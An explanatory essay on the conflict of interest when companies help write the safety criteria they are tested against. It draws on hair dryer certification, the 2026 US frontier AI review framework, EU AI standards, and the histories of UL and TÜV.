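# Independent testing of a company against safety criteria it helped write

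## What is the conflict of interest when a company is certified against rules it helped write?

In product certification, an outside organisation checks a product against written requirements and vouches for the result. Electrical appliances, children's products and radio transmitters all go through some version of it. The companies that make such products often help to write the requirements, because they know how the products work and how they fail. They also want their products to pass, which gives them a conflict of interest, meaning an interest that could bias their judgement, whether or not it does.

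The same situation has now arisen in artificial intelligence. In June 2026, the White House issued Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It calls for the government to work "with AI developers" to design a voluntary framework for government review of the most capable AI models.

### The terms

Criteria are the written requirements, thresholds and test methods used to judge a product or a company. Conformity assessment means checking whether the product or company meets them, by testing, inspection or audit. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the standard vocabulary published jointly by two international standards bodies, classifies these checks by who does them. In a first-party check, the maker examines its own product. In a second-party check, the examiner has a user's interest in the product: a buyer, a consumer group, or a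 regulator enforcing consumer protection law. In a third-party check, the examiner is independent of the maker and has no user's interest in the product.

Certification is a third party's formal statement that the product meets the criteria. If the maker issues the statement, it is called a "declaration". In accreditation, a higher body examines the certifier or laboratory and attests that it is competent, impartial and consistent.

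Under these definitions, an outside consultant who acts for a company and under its control still counts as first party, so hiring an outsider does not by itself make a check independent. ISO/IEC define independence as freedom from another organisation's control or authority, with no mention of who wrote the criteria. A laboratory can therefore be wholly independent of a manufacturer in this sense while testing its product against requirements that the manufacturer drafted. A manufacturer that helps develop, revise or approve the rules of a certification scheme is called a "member" of the scheme, whereas a "participant" only operates under the rules. The definitions do not bar a member from submitting its own products.

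### A hair dryer, from standard to mark

A hair dryer contains bare, live heating wires, and people use it next to baths and basins. If a plugged-in dryer falls into water, the current can pass through anyone who is holding it or reaches in for it. The United States Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal agency responsible for such hazards, counted 110 reported electrocutions of this kind from 1980 to 1986 in its rule on dryers, *Substantial Product Hazard List* (2011). The remedy is a circuit interrupter in the plug, which detects leaking current and cuts the power in a fraction of a second.

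Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a private American safety organisation, publishes UL 859, a voluntary standard for household grooming appliances. It requires hair dryers to limit the risk of shock if they fall into water while plugged in, whether switched on or off. The manufacturer sends samples to a laboratory, which runs the prescribed tests and writes a report. Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, stress that the report is only evidence. A certification body uses it to decide whether the dryer meets the standard and, if so, issues the certificate that lets the manufacturer use the certification mark. The body may later retest dryers taken from the factory or from shops, a practice called surveillance.

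The laboratory does not have to belong to the organisation that wrote the standard. In the public directories, CPSC found 16 dryer suppliers listed with UL and another 42 with Intertek, a competing certifier, all for compliance with UL 859. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator of workplace safety, recognises and audits the private laboratories that certify products for use at work.

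What a buyer can learn from the mark depends on what the standard covers. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot standard that covers the electrical safety of the cord but ignores the heating element. Testing to that standard cannot establish that the pot is safe, however well the laboratory does its job.

### Who holds which role

Certification involves six roles: writing the criteria, paying for the check, testing, deciding the outcome, overseeing the tester, and relying on the result. Lawyers and auditors call whoever holds the last role the relying party, who acts on the result and bears the loss if it is wrong. For a hair dryer, different organisations have held most of these roles for decades.

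The arrangements for frontier AI models (those among the most capable of their time) are recent and incomplete. Under the executive order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified benchmarking process to determine which models count as "covered frontier models". The government finalised the review framework in August 2026, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked who had access to it. Separately, six companies that signed a White House accord agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, a deadline reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The government also has a small testing centre in the Commerce Department, now called CAISSI, which is allocated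 $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). In January 2026, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, were still proposing an accreditation programme to oversee the testers.

| Role | Hair dryer | Frontier AI model in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the criteria | UL, with recommendations from CPSC and technical help from industry | The company, in its own safety policy; the NSA director, for the classified threshold; the government together with AI developers, for the review framework |
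| Pays | The manufacturer | The company, for an auditor it hires; the taxpayer, for government testing |
| Tests | UL, Intertek or another laboratory | The company's own staff; outside evaluators under contract; CAISSI |
| Decides | The certification body | The NSA director, on whether a model is covered; the framework for what follows is unpublished |
| Oversees the tester | OSHA, for products used at work; accreditation bodies | No established accreditor; Brundage and colleagues propose one |
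| Relies on the result | Buyers, retailers, CPSC | Users, insurers, investors, policymakers, the public |

The dryer manufacturer pays and has some say in the criteria. The AI company appears in each of the first three rows. Its hired auditor may not count as a third party, depending on how much the company controls the work. Brundage and colleagues report that developers can currently have substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. Government testing probably counts as second-party checking under ISO/IEC's wording, since the government acts for the people who would suffer the harm. This isn't necessarily a weakness, because a second party has its own reasons to be strict.

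### Two places where bias can enter

A company can get a favourable result in two ways. It can influence the criteria so that its product will pass (biased criteria), or it can benefit from a tester who applies fair criteria leniently (biased application).

In the familiar form of bias, the laboratory applies the criteria too leniently, by overlooking a failed sample, repeating a test until the product passes, or reading an ambiguous clause in its client's favour.

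Biased criteria are harder to detect, because everyone may follow the rules correctly. A company on the drafting committee can argue for leaving out a hazard, for a threshold just below what its product already achieves, or for a test method on which its product does well. Criteria can be biased without being lax. Carnahan and Phelps distinguish a performance standard for water pipes, which states the pressure a pipe must withstand, from a design standard, which requires copper of a given gauge and diameter. A copper pipe manufacturer might well prefer the design standard, which excludes stainless steel however strong it is.

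Some simple arithmetic shows why an independent tester deals with only one of these problems. Let *g* be the share of dangerous products that satisfy the criteria as written, and *m* the chance that the tester passes a dangerous product that does not satisfy them. If the tester passes everything that meets the criteria, the share of dangerous products that end up with the mark is

*g* + (1 − *g*) × *m*.

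With invented values of 0.2 for *g* and 0.1 for *m*, the share is 0.28. A perfectly independent tester who never makes a mistake reduces *m* to zero and the share to 0.20, but lowering it further requires changing the criteria.

The hair dryer is a real case of a large *g*. From October 1987 until the end of 1990, UL 859 required protection only when the switch was off. A dryer that could kill someone who dropped it in the bath while using it was therefore entitled to the mark, and a laboratory that approved it had done nothing wrong. CPSC staff estimated that protection in the "off" position alone would leave about eight deaths a year among children under ten. Some models on sale in 1990 already protected in both positions, but buyers could not identify them by the mark. CPSC told people in *Some New Hair Dryers Offer Improved Electrocution Protection When Immersed In Water* to look for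 a rectangular plug with a reset button as well as the mark.

The requirement for both positions took effect on 1 January 1991. Reported electrocutions had averaged 9.75 a year from 1987 to 1990, and CPSC counted an average of 1.71 a year from 1991 to 1997. The new clause can't be credited with the whole drop, because about 80 million dryers with no protection at all were still in use in 1990 and people were gradually throwing them away. Nothing in CPSC's accounts suggests that manufacturers wrote the gap into the criteria to suit themselves. The criteria were deficient, but perhaps nobody biased them. Either way, a laboratory can apply deficient criteria faithfully and still certify a dangerous dryer.

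A tester who notices that the criteria are poor can say so, since ISO/IEC allow a test report to include opinions. But the certification decision depends only on whether the product meets the stated requirements. For AI, Brundage and colleagues would let auditors define metrics and criteria themselves, instead of validating approaches the company has already picked. Auditors could then address biased criteria, but they would also be judging the company against criteria they had written, which accountants call a self-review threat.

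### What threatens a tester's independence

Accountants have long classified the pressures on an auditor's judgement, and their scheme applies to laboratories and AI evaluators with little change. The current ethics code of the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA, 2025) lists five, which it calls threats.

- Self-interest is the threat that a financial or other stake will sway the judgement, as when an accountant has a direct financial interest in the client.
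- Self-review arises when accountants have to rely on their own earlier work, for example in reporting on how well a financial system operates after they installed it.
- Advocacy means promoting the client's position so far that objectivity suffers, as an accountant might by lobbying for legislation on the client's behalf.
- Familiarity is the excess of sympathy that grows out of a long or close relationship, such as that of an audit team member who has worked on the same client for years.
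- Intimidation covers actual or perceived pressure that deters an accountant from acting objectively, for instance a client's threat to dismiss the firm over a professional disagreement.

An auditor who writes criteria and then applies them has a self-review problem, because they are badly placed to notice anything the criteria miss.

The code gives another example of intimidation, in which an accountant feels pressured to agree with a client because the client has more expertise on the matter. A company that drafted a requirement has a similar advantage, because it can tell the tester, with some authority, what the requirement was supposed to mean. So a company that helped write the criteria can also influence how they are applied, even when the tester has no financial reason to be lenient.

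IESBA requires accountants to reduce each threat to an acceptable level by removing its cause, applying a safeguard (such as having an uninvolved colleague review the work), or declining the job. A threat is at an acceptable level if a reasonable and informed outsider would probably conclude that the accountant had complied with the code's principles. But all five threats concern the person doing the checking, so an auditor could keep all five at an acceptable level and still apply criteria that the client had shaped.

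### Why let companies take part at all?

There are three serious reasons not to resolve the conflict by keeping companies out of the drafting. First, the people who build a product usually know more than anyone else about how it fails. Second, a requirement that no one can meet at a reasonable price will either be ignored or keep useful products off the market. Third, much of what a good criterion for AI would have to measure lies inside the companies. Brundage and colleagues want far more outside scrutiny than exists today, but they accept that many of the details are legitimately confidential and need experts to interpret them. Outsiders drafting alone might end up measuring whatever is visible from outside.

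The hair dryer supports this case. According to CPSC, its own research showed that a miniature circuit interrupter was feasible, and a leading manufacturer then developed the technology into an inexpensive component. By 2011 the agency estimated that more than 95 per cent of dryers on sale complied with the UL standards. *The impact of immersion protection requirements on hair dryer electrocutions* (2012) compared death rates before and after the requirements, adjusting for the number of dryers in use and for homes that already had protective circuits. It estimated that the requirements cut the death rate by 96.6 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 90.8 to 98.8), preventing about 280 deaths between 1987 and 2007. The study measured the effect of the requirements, not industry's part in them, but it is hard to imagine such wide compliance with a voluntary standard if the fix had been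 expensive.

The same expertise is also an argument against the company's involvement. A company that knows how its product fails also knows which tests it would fail, and it can oppose those tests with technical arguments that nobody else in the room can check. When it says something is "not feasible", it may be making an honest engineering judgement or it may mean "not profitable", and outsiders cannot easily tell which. It therefore matters that the pressure to cover the "on" position came from CPSC, which had studied how small children behave and had itself tested the feasibility of the interrupter. The demand did not depend on the manufacturer's goodwill, even though the manufacturer's knowledge made the remedy cheap.

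How far this carries over to AI is uncertain. A government agency could test a hair dryer by dropping it in water, and could count the people hair dryers had killed. An outside assessor of a frontier model often cannot tell under what conditions the developer ran its safety evaluations or, as Brundage and colleagues point out, whether it softened or withheld bad results. This makes the companies' knowledge more valuable to the people drafting the criteria, but also makes it much harder for anyone to detect when companies use that knowledge in their own favour.

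## Which AI safety criteria have AI companies helped to write?

The best-documented American case is the framework that the government wrote under Executive Order 14409. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google saw a draft and sent back joint edits before officials finished it in August 2026. Reporters have identified one request from the companies that the White House accepted. According to some accounts, the companies set the threshold for review, but this is hard to reconcile with the text of the order.

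### What the order sets up

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. In April, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Tom's Hardware describes the order as a response to Mythos and similar models, which can help defenders repair such flaws or help attackers exploit them. The order gave federal agencies 60 days to produce a benchmark and a framework, and developers have a different role in each.

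The classified benchmark tests what a model can do in cyber operations, and the NSA director sets the threshold for coverage after consulting other officials. The order the White House issued gives developers no role in setting the threshold, but it allows officials to share assessments with them "as appropriate".

Developers help to design the voluntary framework. It lets a developer ask whether a model still under development is covered, and give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The developer also helps to choose these partners. Because they get the model before the public does, the government's access may come well before public release. News reports often say only that the review precedes public release.

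The benchmark measures how capable a model is, to determine whether the government should look at it. Unlike a product certification scheme, the order sets no risk limit that a model must meet before release, and it provides for no certificate afterwards. It also rules out any reading that would authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. Just Security, an online forum on law and national security, points out that the administration could not lawfully have imposed such a scheme without statutory authority.

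Outsiders learn very little when a model goes through review. CBS News reported in September that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results, or even say whether they took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive", but customers can't conclude from this that Astra passed.

### The companies' part in it

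Before the order was signed, White House officials briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans around the end of April, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The plans then became milder. Tom's Hardware reports that an early, unsigned draft would have made the review mandatory. TechTarget's *What Trump's AI executive order means for CIOs* mentions a reported version with 90 days of access, while the signed order has 30.

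Both changes suited the companies, but neither outlet says who asked for them. Trump also had his own reason. According to CBS News, he called off a first signing because he did not want the government to slow innovation. It is plausible but unproven that the companies influenced the order itself.

The evidence about the framework is firmer. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director reportedly sent a draft to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the three companies jointly submitted edits. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* also reports that they gave feedback on a draft before the 1 August deadline.

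The content of only one request is publicly known. It concerns A/B testing, in which a company gives different versions of a product to different groups of users and compares the results. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*, citing a Politico report, says the companies wanted to keep doing this during development without government interference, and that the White House agreed.

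That concession limits how much of a model's development the review covers, but as far as anyone has reported, it does not change the test of the model's capabilities. Its effect depends on how many people may use a test version before the government examines it, and nobody has published the wording. The other edits remain unknown, including any that the White House rejected. Because the three rivals wrote jointly, none of them could easily tilt the framework against the other two, but companies that had not seen the draft lacked that protection.

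A wider group of companies came to the White House on 4 August. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, lists Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft alongside OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as smaller companies. By then it may have been too late to change the framework. The Information, citing people familiar with the matter, described the meeting as a review of the completed framework, but Forlini called the text a current draft and thought it unclear whether it was final. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the companies present agreed to the arrangement, but Campus Technology notes that the White House announced no agreement.

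Here, a company counts as a co-author of criteria if they apply to it and it either helped draft them or formally commented on drafts. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google meet that definition for the framework. Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia do not, because they only attended a briefing on it.

People briefed on the August meetings told reporters some of what the framework contains. According to Axios' *Scoop*, it covers closed-source models, whose developers don't release the underlying files, if the models have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk, but it doesn't clearly define either condition. It excludes open models, which anyone can download. Officials from several parts of the administration review each model in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses the model. They reportedly encouraged companies to submit versions as close to release as possible.

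Some of this looks like a burden the companies would not have chosen, so they probably did not get everything they wanted. Axios reports limits on employees' access to the model during the 30 days, and Nolan takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff, who often use unreleased models in their work.

The undefined terms are more worrying. A company may have little chance to influence a numerical threshold that the NSA keeps secret, but it can argue about whether its new model is "state of the art", and it will usually know more about the model than the officials it is arguing with.

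### Did five companies design the threshold?

A stronger claim, which circulated in the summer of 2026, is that five companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI) are "co-designing" the threshold for mandatory government scrutiny, and that their models have already cleared the system. Enterprise DNA, which sells AI training and advice to businesses, makes this claim in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Writing the Rules They Must Clear*. It credits an investigation that the news site Tech Times published on 28 July, but names no official, document or participant as evidence.

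Most of the claim conflicts with the order. The review is voluntary, as Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) itself reported in June. The NSA director sets the threshold, and only the framework is to be designed "with AI developers". No model could have cleared that framework, because officials had not yet finished it.

The list of five may come from a different arrangement involving the same companies. Claims Journal (2026) reported that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May to give the Commerce Department's testing centre early access to their models, joining OpenAI and Anthropic. Letting the government test its model does not by itself give a company a say in the threshold, and the reports about the draft framework name only three companies.

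Noqta, summarising a Financial Times report, described advanced talks between the White House and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic over a framework that would set benchmarks, review timelines and rules on customer access. If the talks did cover benchmarks, the three companies may have had some influence on the tests too. The framework also reportedly defines which models it covers. Changing that definition could exempt a model from review without changing the NSA's threshold.

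It is fair to say that three companies edited a document that helps determine what the government reviews. No public evidence supports the allegation that five companies wrote the classified threshold.

### The dispute over secrecy

The framework was still secret when Conner wrote in October, so outsiders could not tell whether officials had changed it since August. The White House accord on outside auditors is a separate one-page document signed in September, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

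The order does not require this much secrecy. Axios noted that the order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that the administration had no obligation to broadcast everything that was unclassified.

The complaint most relevant to co-authorship is that secrecy favours the companies that have read the rules. In September, more than 25 organisations from the political left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) summarises their argument that secrecy entrenches the biggest laboratories while everyone else works without knowing the rules. Small developers can't prepare for a review whose terms they have never seen. Campus Technology adds that they may also lack the security staff and government contacts to get through one.

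The reported exclusion of open models complicates the charge of favouritism. Nolan reports that some observers thought it would help companies trying to catch up, since they would face fewer obstacles. Others feared that customers would move to closed models because they looked "government-approved". Neither she nor Axios says who asked for the exclusion, so it would be unfair to call it a favour to the three co-authors. It is also an odd safety measure, because it leaves out the downloadable Chinese models that most worry US officials.

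Other critics object that no independent party can check the work. Campus Technology reports that five Democratic senators wrote to the administration on 3 August to ask how officials would classify a model as a national security risk, whether independent experts would take part and how a developer could appeal. They asked for an unclassified answer, with a classified annex if necessary.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, warned in July that a voluntary scheme could miss risks if major developers declined to take part, if the review was too short, or if officials set narrow criteria for covered models. A self-interested company helping to write the criteria would want them to be narrow, and only people with access to the criteria can check whether they are.

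Some of the secrecy is easy to defend. Campus Technology concedes that attackers could use a published test of offensive hacking skill to judge and improve their own systems. A company that knew the test items could also train its model to score just below the threshold. Secrecy only partly prevents this, because the order allows officials to share assessments with the companies the benchmark applies to.

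A Semafor column on the framework offers a different defence, that the government does not have much to hide yet. Researchers still don't know exactly how large language models work, safety testing relies on lessons from past mistakes, and few people expect anyone to certify a model as "safe". On this view, the framework mainly helps the government prepare early for what is coming.

Immature science would explain the missing pass mark. It is a weaker reason to hide the procedure, since readers could see for themselves that the criteria were immature. It also gives companies more room to influence a draft, because officials have little settled evidence to contradict them with.

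In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that the tests should stay classified but asks the government to publish most of the rest. She cites export control as a precedent. For decades, the government published thresholds, such as encryption bit length, so that companies could work out their obligations, while keeping its assessment methods secret.

She wants officials to state which kinds of AI capability trigger a review and what standard of evidence applies. A developer would get written reasons, could appeal to another authority, and could release the model by default if the review missed its deadline. The public would get yearly figures on the number of reviews, their length and their outcomes. She would not rely on a simple limit on the computing power used in training, because developers can arrange their work to stay under it, and further training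 that uses little computing power can add capabilities without crossing it.

De Mooy's proposal resolves the objection about cyber tests and would let outsiders search the criteria for gaps. To learn how any gaps got there, they would also need the draft and the companies' edits.

### How voluntary is it?

The companies' influence over the framework matters more if they can't in practice refuse the review. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. De Mooy says the shutdown lasted nineteen days. Two weeks after the controls, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and by 8 July it had approval for a broad launch.

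The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites these events as proof that the framework is voluntary in name only. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank with quite different politics, had reached much the same conclusion in June.

These events took place before officials had finished the framework, and in Anthropic's case the government used a separate legal power. They are weak evidence of how a review under the framework works, but they do show why a developer might hesitate to decline one. Campus Technology points out that the government also has leverage through contracts, research funding and classified work. If companies do in practice need the government's approval to launch, three of them have helped to edit the terms.

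### Company participation in Europe

The European Union has made more of its criteria public than the United States has. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the classified American benchmark with the EU AI Act's published criteria for sorting systems into risk tiers. But companies also take part in the detailed drafting in the EU.

Harmonised standards supply much of the detail of the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A system that meets one of these standards is legally presumed to comply with the matching requirements. Joint Technical Committee 21, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC run together, drafts the standards. Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, examined the committee in *Bias Baked In*, published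 in January 2025. It counted 143 members and classed 55 per cent of them as coming from companies or consultancies.

The number of company experts who help write a standard is a poor guide to how much control companies have over it. National standards bodies, not individual experts, hold the formal votes on a European standard, so a corporate majority among the experts cannot adopt a text on its own. However, the experts settle the wording and test methods before the vote, and a company's technical knowledge matters most at that stage.

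The European Commission organised the drafting of a Code of Practice for general-purpose models, such as those OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build, and published it on 10 July 2025. The AI Act expressly allows the Commission's AI Office to invite model providers to help draw up such codes. Independent experts chaired the working groups and wrote the text. Nearly a thousand participants, including academics and civil society groups, could comment, and the providers also had separate workshops with the chairs.

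Signing the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, and a company that signs can use the code to show that it complies with the AI Act. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so the drafters evidently did not give every provider what it wanted. Yet that chapter leaves a central decision to each company, which defines the levels of risk it will accept and justifies them to the AI Office. A provider that commented on the code therefore helped write the general rules and also sets its own risk threshold under them.

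European drafting probably gives companies at least as much access as the American process did, and to more of the detail, but outsiders can also see more of it. The Commission published successive drafts of the code, so critics can compare them, see where a requirement has weakened and ask who wanted the change. Working drafts of the harmonised standards are much harder to obtain. For the American framework, critics have only the order and what people at the meetings have told reporters.

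## How did certification bodies tied to industry keep their credibility?

For well over a century, manufacturers and shipowners have had close ties to the bodies that certify their products and ships, and buyers have mostly trusted the certificates. The usual explanation is that these bodies were backed by insurers, who lose money when a bad product passes. This explains the early decades well, but it explains much less about the period since, when the companies being tested have paid most of the fees.

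UL, which publishes the hair dryer standard, is the best documented of these bodies, but it wrote or sponsored many of the documents. Its authorised history, *Engineering Progress* (Underwriters Laboratories, 2016), borrows some passages from the historian Scott Knowles. *A Symbol of Safety* (Brearley, 1923) is an admiring study copyrighted by UL. Both books are most credible where they reprint old letters or include facts that are awkward for UL.

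### A laboratory for fire insurers

In 1892 fire insurers considered refusing to insure the Chicago World's Fair, where builders had run miles of electrical wiring behind walls of plaster and jute. They brought in William Henry Merrill, a young electrical engineer from Boston, to inspect it, and agreed to provide cover partly because of his inspections. In 1894 he opened a laboratory above a fire patrol station with about $350 of equipment. UL Research Institutes' *Our History* mentions "modest support" from two regional insurers' organisations. According to the authorised history, some electrical manufacturers also backed him, so the laboratory had ties to industry from the start.

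If Merrill passed a faulty switch and a warehouse burned down, an insurer paid for the warehouse. Brearley said openly that the insurers had founded UL for "purposes of pure self-interest". An insurer can cover a dangerous product if it knows how dangerous the product is and charges the right premium. If it underestimates the danger, it loses money on claims, and if it overestimates it, it overcharges its customers. The insurers therefore wanted an accurate tester, which served the public well as long as the public and the insurers worried about the same losses.

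These bodies did not always keep their credibility. In his first official test, in March 1894, Merrill reported that an asbestos paper sold as insulation would not burn but absorbed water. Underwriters Laboratories concedes that its work, along with that of other fire experts, helped make asbestos popular in houses and schools, and that inhaling it later proved deadly. It also claims that asbestos saved many lives in fires, which may well be true. The gap was in the test criteria, as with the early hair dryer standard. A fire insurer in 1894 had no financial reason to ask whether a material harmed people's lungs.

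Merrill incorporated Underwriters Laboratories (UL) in 1901. Its charter allowed it to make contracts with manufacturers "respecting the recommendation" of their appliances to insurance organisations. Manufacturers were the clients, and insurers relied on the results. In 1903 the National Board of Fire Underwriters, the insurers' national association, put up money for a fireproof building. UL wrote its first standard, for tin-clad fire doors, that year, according to Wernick's company profile *Underwriters Laboratories, Inc*. If a door that met the standard failed in a fire, the organisations that had financed the laboratory would bear part of the loss.

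### Inspectors in the factory

Testing a sample shows little about units made later, particularly if the manufacturer chose the sample. UL started its label service in 1906 to address this problem. UL Research Institutes' *Lessons Learned From Chicago’s Tragic Iroquois Theatre Fire* traces the service partly to the 1903 fire, which killed some 600 people. UL's founder, William Merrill, was apparently struck by how easily people could sell fire protection products that did not work.

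In Brearley's account, an engineer visited the factory after the laboratory tests to see whether it could produce the device in quantity. UL then wrote a handbook telling the local inspector what to examine in that product, and gave the manufacturer a copy. The inspector checked the first batch against the handbook before UL released any labels. Regular inspections followed, some unannounced. The manufacturer had to consult UL before changing the device, even to improve it, and lost the right to the label if the goods fell below the requirements.

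One manufacturer who made UL-labelled products in twelve plants told UL that its inspections were unnecessary because his own specifications were stricter. UL's inspectors found that some of the plants ignored those specifications and that none of his own inspectors was rejecting defective products. He had been unaware of these problems, not hiding them, and took three years to fix them. The anecdote comes from a book friendly to UL, but it shows that factory inspections can find problems that laboratory tests cannot.

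Some manufacturers seem to have resisted UL's label service, although Brearley later wrote that industry received it "with great favor". An early report reproduced in Building Code Resource Library's *Fire Protection History Part 49.00* says that makers of rubber-covered wire came to terms only after five years of discussion, and that some makers of fire hose were still holding out. An official of the insurers' board wrote to Merrill about "the wire controversy, the hose suit, and the Milburn Acetylene suit", and worried that such disputes would draw in the board. These disputes are better evidence of UL's independence than Brearley's story of the grateful manufacturer who gave four engineers a thousand-dollar watch each and had to take them back, because manufacturers do not usually go to court with a tester they control.

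### The manufacturers begin to pay

UL separated financially from the insurers' board in about 1917 (Wernick says 1916) and began to rely on manufacturers' fees. The change may have been more gradual than either date suggests, since Merrill complained to the board that its press notices exaggerated how much it contributed each year and that UL's published accounts did not support them.

Manufacturers had to pay UL whether their products passed or failed, and about half the products submitted in this period passed. Because the fee did not depend on the result, UL lacked the most obvious incentive to be lenient, but it still had a financial reason to pass products. Those that passed needed factory inspections, which UL also charged for, so a pass could bring in money for years, while a failure would bring in at most the fee for a second test if the manufacturer tried again.

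Insurers had the most to lose from a bad product, because they would have to pay for any fire it caused, and they still had a large say in UL's decisions. In 1921 UL's board elected A. G. Dugan, a manager at the Hartford Fire Insurance Company, as its chairman, and he held the post until 1938. UL also had councils of outside experts for each field, many of them prominent insurance underwriters, who had to approve the engineers' findings before a product could get the label. The electrical council had 48 members. Knowles regards the creation of these councils as a significant moment in the history of risk prevention. The councils also explain how UL could take manufacturers' money without obvious damage to its credibility.

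Accounts of UL disagree about how far its engineers kept their distance from clients. The authorised history reports that UL took pride in not acting as consulting engineers for products that failed. Yet Brearley boasts that "in hundreds of cases" successful products owed much to criticism the engineers offered before the formal test. An engineer who suggests an improvement and then tests the improved product faces a self-review threat. The council's approval would have reduced that threat, since its members had not given the advice.

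Insurers could also make certification nearly compulsory without any law. Wernick writes that in the early 1920s, aeroplane owners needed a UL certificate of airworthiness to get insurance.

### Writing standards and testing against them

UL wrote standards because its engineers learned what went wrong with products by testing them. After testing many irons or rolls of roofing, they could set a minimum that every product of that kind had to meet. This made good use of their knowledge, but it also gave UL an interest in defending its standards, since UL would share the blame if a poor standard led it to certify a dangerous product.

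At first, little besides the councils separated writing standards from testing devices at UL. In 1914 UL agreed to divide some of the work with the insurers' board and the National Fire Protection Association, which writes fire codes. All three cooperated on rules for installing equipment, while UL alone judged whether a device was technically suitable. This kept UL from controlling all fire safety rules, but it still wrote the standards for devices and tested devices against them.

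In the 1970s consumer advocates complained that UL was too close to industry. UL defended its methods before Congress and, according to the authorised history, created a consumer advisory council so that manufacturers' views would not dominate. Wernick dates the council to 1967, which would make it less of a response to those complaints. In 2000 UL announced a more formal arrangement, under which panels would draft standards and vote on them. An encyclopedia entry on UL lists the intended members as consumer organisations, manufacturers, trade associations and regulators. The panels took some power over the criteria away from UL, which did the testing, but they also made manufacturers full co-authors of the standards for their own products by giving them a vote.

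In 2012 UL moved its testing, inspection and certification business into a for-profit company wholly owned by its non-profit parent, which kept standards and research. UL's president, Keith Williams, said that people are naturally suspicious when a non-profit becomes a for-profit, because directors have often made a lot of money that way. UL presented the parent's full ownership as the safeguard against this.

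UL Standards & Engagement, the non-profit that publishes the standards, was the sole owner of the for-profit company, by then called UL Solutions, until it listed on the New York Stock Exchange in April 2024 (UL Solutions, 2024). Latham & Watkins (2024), the law firm that advised on the sale, reports that the non-profit sold 38.87 million shares at $28 each (nearly $1.1 billion in total) and that none of the money went to the testing company. The non-profit offered another 12.5 million shares in December 2025 (UL Solutions, *Prospectus Supplement*, 2025).

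Different organisations now write the standards and test against them, but the one that writes them has made a great deal of money from the testing business and still owns some shares in it. This could bias it towards stricter standards as well as laxer ones, since a standard that required more testing would bring in more fees. The shareholders would lose money if a scandal damaged the mark, or if manufacturers moved to a more accommodating laboratory, which is more common than a scandal.

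Competition may have done more than the reorganisation to separate writing standards from testing products. For most of its history UL had a near-monopoly. In the 1980s a smaller laboratory, MET, successfully challenged the federal workplace rules that named UL, and in 1989 it became the first laboratory recognised under a new programme open to rivals. Other laboratories could then certify products to UL's standards, as Intertek does with hair dryers. UL can no longer count on testing every product its standards cover, but a manufacturer who dislikes one laboratory's reading of a standard can now try another.

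UL felt pressure from its competitors. Williams recalled that UL had become "like a government service in some ways" while its rivals were "very client oriented". Between 2001 and 2004 his predecessor cut 2,400 jobs, hired about as many new people, and added 400 customer-service staff who largely separated engineers from their clients. By 2004 nearly half the workforce had less than four years' experience at UL. The authorised history calls this a "brain drain", and UL later rehired some of those it had laid off. Separating engineers from clients may have reduced the risk that they would grow too friendly with manufacturers, but inexperienced engineers are easier to persuade.

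### Boiler owners and shipowners

Companies that owned dangerous equipment started the German inspection bodies known as TÜV. In 1865 a steam boiler exploded at a brewery, killing one person and injuring several. More than 20 entrepreneurs then founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*). German states later accepted such associations' inspections in place of those by their own officials.

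Industry funded the boiler inspection association and supplied its members, but those members had good reason to want honest inspections. An owner who talked the inspector into overlooking a crack would have risked an explosion that could destroy his building and kill his workers or himself. Because the association also provided insurance, the other members would have paid part of the damages, so each had a reason to care about the others' boilers.

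Koivula and Tlaie offer this history as a model for AI, and want trusted testers in place before a disaster. The brewery is a weaker precedent than they suggest, because a brewer who skipped an inspection risked being hurt by his own boiler, while an AI model could mainly harm people who have nothing to do with the company. The TÜV bodies themselves went on to certify companies whose failures would mainly hurt other people. One of them, TÜV Rheinland, certified the quality system of a French company that was making breast implants from unapproved silicone, harming the patients who received them.

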